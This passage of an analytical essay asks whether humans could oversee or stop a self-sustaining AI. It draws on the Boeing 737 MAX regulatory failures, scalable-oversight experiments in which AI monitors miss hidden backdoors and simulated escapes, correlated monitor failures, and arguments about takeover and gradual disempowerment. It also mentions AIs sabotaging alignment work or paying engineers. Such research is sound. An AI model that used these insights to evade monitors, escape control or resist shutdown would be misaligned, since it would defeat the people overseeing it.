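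The findings also weaken Landry's use of the case. He argues that failures happen where nobody thought to look, but Boeing and the FAA had been looking here for a decade. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) quotes the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". The door plug is good evidence that overseers can know about a fault and fail to fix it, but it does little to support the claim that some faults escape every observer.

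### What the regulator could still do

The FAA could still act against Boeing even though its independence was damaged. The day after the door plug came off, it grounded 171 aircraft until they were inspected. Airlines finished all but four of the inspections by the end of January and found the bolts in place on every aircraft they checked. The FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, sent additional inspectors to its factory and began hiring at least 15 more.

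The grounding after the second MAX crash was far more costly. The aircraft was still out of service worldwide a year later, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

That grounding came late. The MAX had kept flying for the 132 days between the two crashes. The FAA may have acted faster in 2024 because it had learned from the delay, but the evidence was also much easier to interpret. Anybody can see a hole in the side of an aircraft, whereas understanding the MCAS fault took knowledge that was mostly at Boeing. Relying on the company's judgement probably does the most harm when outsiders cannot interpret a failure themselves.

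Commercial flying remains very safe. The inspector general criticised the FAA but, in the same audit, credited it with "an excellent safety record". The FAA has delegated work for half a century without general disaster, so an overseer can evidently rely on a company's experts for a long time and still do useful work. But the FAA has allies in airlines, crews and passengers, who all want to avoid crashes. Crashes are also public, so the FAA never has to wait for Boeing to report one. The overseers of a self-sustaining AI that slowly poisoned the soil might have neither advantage.

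After the door plug blowout, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factory and held weekly meetings between senior officials and the company. Closer contact alone does not compromise an overseer. The failures of the MAX years came from dependence on Boeing's reports, engineers and goodwill, and an FAA inspector in the factory reduces the dependence on reports and engineers. Whether she would stay independent after ten years there is less certain. Repairing the oversight system takes much longer than grounding aircraft. The FAA's target dates for changes that the inspector general recommended in 2024 run as late as March 2028.

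One of Boeing's remedies works without changing anyone's loyalties. Its redesigned door plug has extra devices that hold it in place if the bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the cabin wall over it unless those devices are engaged. A removed bolt stays hanging on a cord in plain sight, so an inspector can see the problem without relying on a written record. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

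### People who supervise machines

People who oversee an AI will often rely on software to judge for them, as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. In their review of the literature, Manheim and Homewood list familiar criticisms of such arrangements, including that operators lose track of what is happening and trust the machine too much or too little. They cite a paper from 1983 to show that these problems are not unique to AI. They think a person in the loop can control the system effectively instead of rubber-stamping its decisions, but only if engineers design for it and can show why it works.

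The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on two flights in a row. On the first, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to turn off two switches, which cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported the warnings but not the use of the switches. The next day's crew had neither the third pilot nor that information, and they counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they crashed. The two crews may have differed in other ways, so this is not an experiment, but it suggests that an observer with nothing else to do can notice what busy operators miss, and that an incomplete report can keep others from learning what the observer found.

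An experiment on reliance would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without automated advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count how many of the wrong answers each group caught. Counting only correct decisions would be misleading. If an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right, a reviewer who approves everything also scores 950, but she is useless as an overseer because she catches none of the 50 errors. Another reviewer decides every case before seeing the AI's answer and is right 90% of the time. She scores only 900, but she is useful as an overseer because she disagrees with the AI on 45 of its 50 errors. She also disagrees with it on 95 cases that it got right, so someone has to examine 140 disagreements to find the 45 errors.

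Even tests of human performance can lose their independence. When the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used simulators to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, so that it could replace Boeing's assumptions with its own measurements. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### AI that helps to oversee AI

AI monitors could make up for some of the speed and capacity that human overseers lack. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". It argues that this gap could shrink or grow when companies automate their AI research.

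Suppose people check ten of an AI's 100 daily actions, leaving 90 unchecked. The company then adds an AI monitor that can check 500 actions a day, but also speeds up the AI to 1,000 actions a day. Overseers now check 50 times as many actions as before, but the number they miss has risen from 90 to 500. The company might also leave some of its monitoring capacity unused because of cost or negligence.

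The monitor also has to be able to judge a system that may be more capable than it is. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in capability between it and the system it oversees. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Under this rating system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

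They then modelled a chain in which each trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if it passes. Every step has to succeed for the chain to work. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
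| Mafia | Help a group find its one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further when the final system is stronger. Oversight worked best in debate because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

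Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on whether the task favours the overseer or the system. If greater ability helps both sides equally and the task favours neither, an overseer facing a system 400 points stronger succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance of success at each step to 24 per cent, but both steps succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds half the time and two steps succeed 58 per cent of the time. Making the overseer's task easier therefore helps more than adding overseers. A chain also relies by design on the judgement of systems that are themselves overseen, because each overseer after the first is an AI that an earlier one had to assess.

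These were games between language models, with no human overseers. Engels and colleagues note that acting out an escape is very different from escaping, and that the hidden functions in the programs were often obvious to people. An AI monitor and a human reviewer can therefore miss different things, which is a good reason to use both.

### When two checks share a fault

Suppose two monitors examine the same 10,000 failures, and each misses 1 per cent, or 100. If their misses are independent, the second monitor misses 1 per cent of the 100 that got past the first, so one failure in 10,000 escapes both.

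Now suppose half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as the wrong figure for the solvent's half-life. Both monitors miss those 50 failures, and on average they both miss less than one more by chance. About 0.5 per cent of failures escape, 50 times as many as when the misses were independent, although each monitor is as accurate as before.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Failures that escape both, out of 10,000 |
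|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would still let about 50 failures through. Replacing the second monitor with an independent inspector who misses half of all failures would also let about 50 through, because she would catch 50 of the 100 that the first monitor missed. A mediocre outside check can therefore be as useful as an excellent one that shares the system's faults.

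Overseers can measure some of this overlap. They could plant 10,000 known faults and count how many escape both monitors, and they could easily tell a result near 50 from a result near one. But the test reveals only the shared weaknesses that its designers thought to include. If the designers also used the wrong half-life, they would not plant a fault that exposes the error. Landry's point about what people leave out of their models applies fully to this test.

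### Which safeguards protect against which route

Each route needs its own protection, and a safeguard that works well against one may do nothing about another.

| Safeguard | Reliance on reports | Reliance on tools or staff | Reward for letting the system run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | Strong protection | Some, because a reading can contradict bad advice | None |
| Separate staff | Some, if they can inspect for themselves | Strong, if they know enough to disagree | Some, if they do not hope to work for the company |
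| Separate funding | Indirect, by paying for sensors | Indirect, by paying for experts | Strong |
| Separate suppliers | Some, if the instruments have different faults | Strong for software that was built differently | Little |

At Boeing, an inspection that did not depend on the factory's paperwork could have revealed that the bolts were missing, while separate funding would not have put them back. For MCAS, the FAA needed its own engineers who understood the software and a rule requiring Boeing's representatives to report what they knew. Neither would have helped much if senior managers had kept overruling their experts.

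Separate suppliers matter most for AI monitors. A monitor bought from the company being regulated probably has many of the same faults as the AI it monitors, and a competitor's monitor may share some of them if both companies trained on similar data. A simple instrument that works in a different way, such as a thermometer in a river, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

Experts who never work with a company know less about its products. An outside evaluator embedded in the company learns more but may come to see problems as the company does. Regulators could rotate staff before they grow too close to a company, but each new inspector would need time to learn its products. Perrow also warned that every extra check is one more thing that can go wrong.

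The FAA's record supports a limited version of the counter-reply. Close contact gave Boeing many opportunities to weaken the FAA's independence, which did weaken but did not disappear. Congress, the inspector general and the NTSB, which did not depend on Boeing for their budgets or authority, could find the damage and begin to repair it. Their sensors, salaries and experts came from an economy that Boeing did not run, whereas a self-sustaining AI might run most of the economy its overseers would have to draw on.

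## Whether humans can still intervene once the AI no longer needs them

A self-sustaining AI would not need its overseers, so they could not influence it by refusing to work for it or supply it. But they might still be able to stop it. Ellen's definition requires only that the machinery can keep going without people, so an AI could meet the definition and still be unable to keep going if people tried to shut it down.

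### Independent or unstoppable

Whether a system needs people does not determine how hard it is for them to stop it. Wolves in medieval England did not need people, but people exterminated them. Governments that want to shrink the oil industry have found this very hard, even though the industry needs workers and customers every day.

Independence does take away some levers and change others.

| Lever | While the AI needs people | Once it does not |
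|---|---|---|
| Labour | Technicians can strike, and faults pile up over weeks or months | No effect |
| Electricity | Grid operators can cut the supply in minutes | People have to seize or damage power stations that the AI runs |
| Chips | Manufacturers can stop deliveries, with full effect after years | People have to seize or damage the factories |
| Law and money | Courts can give a company orders, and banks can freeze its accounts | Works only on people who still own the machinery or trade with it |
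| Physical force | Police or soldiers can enter a site | The same, unless the AI can keep them out or rebuild faster than they act |

Withholding chips works slowly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that processors in data centres last about five to seven years. If they all lasted six years, and the number in use had been doubling every year when deliveries stopped, most would be nearly new. About 89 per cent would still be running after three years, and about half after five. Losing the ability to withhold chips would therefore make little difference to overseers in an emergency, but losing control of the electricity would seriously weaken their ability to intervene.

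Ellen argues that bombing the planet to destroy such an AI would hurt people more than the machinery, assuming the machinery had enough spare capacity to repair itself. Whether it did would depend on how large the AI had become. If the number of its chip plants doubled every two years, it would grow by about 41 per cent a year. To keep the total from rising, people would have to close about 41 plants in a year that began with 100, and over 4,100 in a year that began with 10,000. An AI that had only just become self-sustaining might have a few plants in known places, and people could probably still stop it, but after twenty years at this rate it would have about a thousand times as many plants.

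People can also come to depend on the AI. If it treats a city's water, the people who can switch it off may not dare to, and they may have forgotten how to treat water themselves. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, relays the argument that people who delegate work to AI lose the capacity to do it, until they can no longer resist. If that is right, an AI could become unstoppable while it still needed people to maintain it.

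### "No People as Pets"

Landry's dialogue "No People as Pets" is the main argument that an independent AI would leave people helpless. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises it for general readers. In condensed form:

1. The AI's hardware will most likely be silicon-based, and making it takes conditions that kill people. Carbon chemistry mostly happens between −100 and 500 °C, and the chemistry of silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C.
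2. Nothing alive eats machines, but machines can use atoms that living things need. They would therefore spread at life's expense unless a barrier kept the two apart.
3. People lack the energy and materials to hold such a barrier, so the machines would have to maintain it.
4. The barrier must never fail, because a single gap could let through machinery that multiplies.
5. The machines would maintain the barrier only in exchange for something. People have three basic things to trade, namely physical labour, intelligence and reproduction.
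6. The machines would work and think better than people, and would have no use for human reproduction.
7. They would therefore have no reason to maintain the barrier.

The third step moves from the claim that the AI doesn't need people to the claim that people can't stop it. Yen infers this from the greater energy and harder materials that machines would command, which again depends on how large the machine economy already is. The fourth step also assumes that nobody reacts to a gap. If one machine got through and the number of machines doubled every two weeks, reaching a million would take about 40 weeks, and people could destroy a dozen machines much more easily than a million.

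Yen asks why the AI could not keep a few quantities, such as temperature, within the range humans can survive. He answers mostly that it would have no reason to. Humans would have a very good reason to do so. If Landry is right about the AI's motives, only humans can be relied on to want these limits, which makes outside oversight more important but leaves open whether humans would have the power to enforce them.

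A reader of Yen's summary objected that the argument shows people cannot be *useful* to the AI but never addresses whether alignment is possible. It therefore restates the familiar problem that an AI will not care about people unless its designers make it care. An AI that valued human life for its own sake would maintain the barrier without getting anything in return. The reader also questioned Yen's definition of AGI, which requires a machine with no limits on the decisions it makes, and saw no strong reason why anyone has to build one.

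Landry answered that alignment depends on metabolism, meaning how a being gets energy and materials from its surroundings and uses them. An agent needs energy to pursue any goal, and it has to spend some of it on keeping itself going. Two agents that live on the same things have a common interest in protecting them. He argues that if their needs differ, their goals will drift apart over time, whatever values they started with. Since machines and people differ down to the molecular level, he expects the drift to be severe.

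Shared needs surely make cooperation easier, but Landry claims a much tighter link. A goldfish lives in conditions that would drown its owner, yet the owner maintains the barrier between them and gets no labour in return. Landry could reply that the owner and the fish are both carbon-based and need much the same planet. But Yen's own summary undermines that reply. To show that even a carbon-based AI would be dangerous, Yen points out that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources despite their very similar biology. So a shared metabolism is not enough for alignment, and the goldfish example suggests that alignment is possible even between beings with quite different needs. Landry's better argument is that selection would gradually remove any concern for humans that put an AI at a disadvantage. This is substrate-needs convergence again, and its strength is just as uncertain here.

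### Constraints from the years of dependence

Another reader, discussing one of Ellen's essays, accepted that the pressure Landry describes is real but doubted that it must determine the outcome. AI is developing while it depends on people and they constrain it. Developers keep the models that behave acceptably and discard others, which is a form of selection. Children learn to use a toilet partly because they evolved to pay attention to adults, and the reader saw alignment research as an attempt to design similar traits into AI.

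Ellen agreed with this description of alignment research. He asked whether engineers could build in constraints that would still hold after the machinery started to rewrite and rebuild itself. He said an infant depends on its parents for survival, as its ancestors did, whereas an AI that no longer needs people gains nothing by listening to them. He also expects selection against obedience to start before the AI is self-sufficient, because closely following instructions limits what it can do to sustain itself.

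That last claim is hard to reconcile with how companies behave now. As long as customers pay for AI, a model that ignores instructions loses business, so selection favours models that at least appear obedient. Ellen's point is much stronger for the period after people stop being customers. Traits that developed while AI depended on people would then have to last without the pressure that produced them.

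The reader offered India's cattle as an example of lasting restraint, since the Hindu majority has long declined to eat an animal it could easily farm for meat. Ellen answered that cows and people need almost the same environment, and that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms. Ellen also argued that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal, because even a small group that stayed on Earth and kept growing could end civilisation within decades. This last point assumes that nobody polices the small group. Most people do not steal, and they pay police to deal with those who do. If 99 per cent of the machines accepted limits, they might help human overseers contain the rest.

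### How human influence could lapse gradually

People might lose their influence long before any AI could manage without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people steer society explicitly, through votes and consumer choices, and implicitly, because governments, companies and armies need them to work, pay taxes and serve, and so have to treat them tolerably well. AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the implicit influence and weakens the explicit influence.

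Suppose the ministry in the solvent example was once funded by taxes on wages. Chip plants then replace most workers, and taxes on the plants now fund the ministry. The ministry can still legally close the plants, and voters still elect the minister. But closing the plants would bankrupt the government, and voters get most of their news and advice from AI that the plants' owners supply. The ministry has lost the ability to act so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and no machine has seized power.

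Kulveit and colleagues expect that if humans lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others, because money shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes what people vote for and buy. They think the loss could be effectively irreversible.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, calls this one of the smarter arguments of its kind but finds it unconvincing. It argues that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet other people rarely coordinate against that person. American and Chinese AIs would be unlikely to coordinate against humans either, so checks and balances should survive. This is a good reply to predictions of an AI conspiracy, but gradual disempowerment does not require one. Two AI-run companies in fierce competition could each independently stop employing people. Individuals today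 also get some protection from laws that exist because institutions need millions of people like them.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies would drive those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving the AIs little to save. Governments could also tax them at more than 50 per cent. People would still decide what to buy, including which films and ideas. He therefore expects aligned AI to concentrate power dangerously among a few humans. He allows that all humans could lose control even if the AI were aligned, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

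Kulveit replied that ownership is worth only as much as the state that enforces it, and that income can be collected in someone's name without giving that person any say over it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue for "His Majesty", who does not decide how to spend it. A reader objected that British kings did not give up power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, rebels drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The history suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back, though it also shows that they can lose.

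Davidson's other main argument is that a slow danger gives people time to see what is going wrong and respond, with AI to help them, and that their motive to act grows as they lose more. He also suspects that mild misalignment would not last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is a different and more familiar danger, or they might lack any motive to help. Davidson thinks people would probably notice a lack of motive, though he grants that the mild misalignment could persist.

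Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes a pattern in such replies. An economist says the state can regulate the economy, a political scientist says culture can correct the state, and someone else says economic power can shape culture. Each is right about how the system they would rely on works today, but all three systems are losing their need for people at the same time.

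Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the original scenario contains many feedback loops that make matters worse but none in which people resist, and that Kulveit's defence of it also leaves out resistance. Jedlička expects strikes, protest movements, political conflict and refusal, some of it well before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. In the same way, a widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could by itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". He borrows the historian Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

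Jedlička shows convincingly that the scenario is incomplete, but resistance may still fail. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, where early choices become too hard to reverse. Davidson's point about timing has a similar weakness, because people lose leverage during the same years in which they learn about the danger. A general strike would be devastating while AI companies need workers, but twenty years later people might understand their position much better and no longer have jobs, so they could not strike.

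### How far AI was from self-sufficiency in late 2026

In late 2026, people still had all the levers in the first column of the table above. The demanding test proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) is whether a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra points out that any major sector of the economy would still stop completely if all the people were removed from it. She also distinguishes ability from deployment, since an AI might be able to run every power station while people still ran them.

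AI research is one area where developers publish figures on how much AI still needs people. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

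An outside test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

These figures are about work on computers, so the 26 per cent does not mean that Anthropic's AI is a quarter of the way to self-sufficiency. An AI that did all of Anthropic's research would still run on chips that people made, with electricity from a grid that people repair. According to AI Impacts, that would be hard to change. Making an advanced chip takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and rival companies have struggled to copy it.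 Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn these skills, as people do.

One reader complained that AI Impacts exaggerates the obstacles because it does not try to solve them from the AI's point of view. An AI could, for example, persuade or pay the engineers it needs. AI Impacts replied that the AI would have to win over a large and scattered group, and that its attempts to practise chip making would be much easier to notice than a hidden intention.

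Cotra thinks AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within five to ten years. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called this more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee considered that pretty unlikely. Cotra also called self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggested asking how many people a given population of AIs needs and how much expertise those people must have.

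The second question probably matters more for oversight. Ten irreplaceable engineers could halt the AI by resigning, but ten thousand labourers who only follow its instructions could not if it could hire others within a week. People might therefore lose most of their leverage years before the AI passes Cotra's test.

### Whether people would be willing to stop it

People with the leverage to stop a self-sustaining AI won't use it if they would rather keep the system running. Landry predicts that once such systems exist, "the tendency of people to keep them operating becomes overwhelming". Owners would lose profits by stopping them, customers would lose services, and governments would fear that a rival state might not stop its own.

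Developers find it hard to stop alone because a company that stops bears the whole cost of doing so but removes only part of the risk. Suppose five companies each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, which makes a combined chance of 4.9 per cent. If one stops, the combined chance falls only to 3.9 per cent, whereas it falls to zero if all five stop.

Anthropic cited competition when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy was not to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This supports Landry's argument, since the company weakened its promise to pause before the promise became hard to keep. Yet Anthropic did pause some of its training later in the year,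 so its written policy was a poor predictor of what it would do.

Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025 about another promise, in which the leading companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety research when AI starts to speed up its own development. None had committed to a specific share of that labour, and competitive pressure at that point could be too strong to resist.

In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow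 down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

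Landry's word "overwhelming" seems too strong for what happened in 2026, when companies accepted real losses and some of their leaders asked for limits. But they only paused training, and stopping a system already in use would take longer and cost more. Even a large majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because its owners have legal rights and the courts take time.

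One of Kulveit's co-authors described a darker possibility, in which leaders understand the danger and accept it. A ruler might settle for a century of wealth and power, after which the AI does as it likes. Others would then feel pressure to do the same to keep up.

### A ban or better oversight

Ellen concludes that people should not build self-sustaining AI at all, and that governments should restrict the companies moving towards it. He has worked with artists, environmentalists and military veterans on lawsuits and lobbying against the copying of data, harmful uses of AI and data centres that pollute.

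A ban relies on the same human institutions whose weaknesses count against external oversight. Ministries can lose their independence and rivals can cheat. But under a ban, these institutions have to prevent construction, which takes years and involves mines, factories and power stations, rather than predict or steer a running system. If a forbidden project took five years to build and inspectors had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, only about 3 per cent of such projects would escape detection. Inspectors could also still use every lever in the table, because an unfinished project needs people.

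The weakest part of a ban on self-sustaining AI is the definition of what it prohibits. Nobody has to announce that they are building such a system. One company could legally automate its mines, another its chip plants and a third its power stations, and the system would become self-sustaining when the last indispensable worker left. A ban would need a rule that inspectors can check, such as requiring people to run certain essential stages of chip making and keep the skills to do so. Companies would press for exceptions because automated plants would be cheaper.

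A ban would also have to last. A ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would have a 39 per cent chance of failing within Ellen's 500 years. That is no better than the shutdown lever in the earlier calculation, assuming one dangerous failure a year. But if a ban failed, the new system would probably be small and people might still be able to destroy it, whereas a failed shutdown would leave them with a system that may already be enormous.

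The best case for a ban holds even if Landry's impossibility argument is false. The reader who brought up India's cattle thought the argument showed at most that the problem was unsolvable in *practice*, and that this would be enough to make building such an AI unwise. Ellen agreed that practical unsolvability would justify restrictions. If nobody can show that overseers would be fast, informed and independent enough, a society can decline to build such an AI while it still can.

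Defenders of oversight can point to the benefits a ban would give up. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that withholding control from AI could be a grave mistake once there was strong evidence that it was deeply aligned. AI that ran its own factories might produce medicines and clean energy at a fraction of today's cost. A country that broke the ban would gain these benefits and perhaps a military advantage, while countries that obeyed it would have no experience of overseeing such systems. Careful oversight would let people automate one stage at a time, watch the effects, and return a stage to human control if something went wrong.

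That plan works only while people can take a stage back, so they must keep spare factories, trained staff and a separate electricity supply, at considerable expense. A ban calls for much the same preparations now, plus inspectors with access to every large chip plant. The two policies differ at the last stage that still depends on people, which a ban would never allow anyone to automate. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch today, when each step of the chip supply chain has only a few key firms, than after automated factories had spread.
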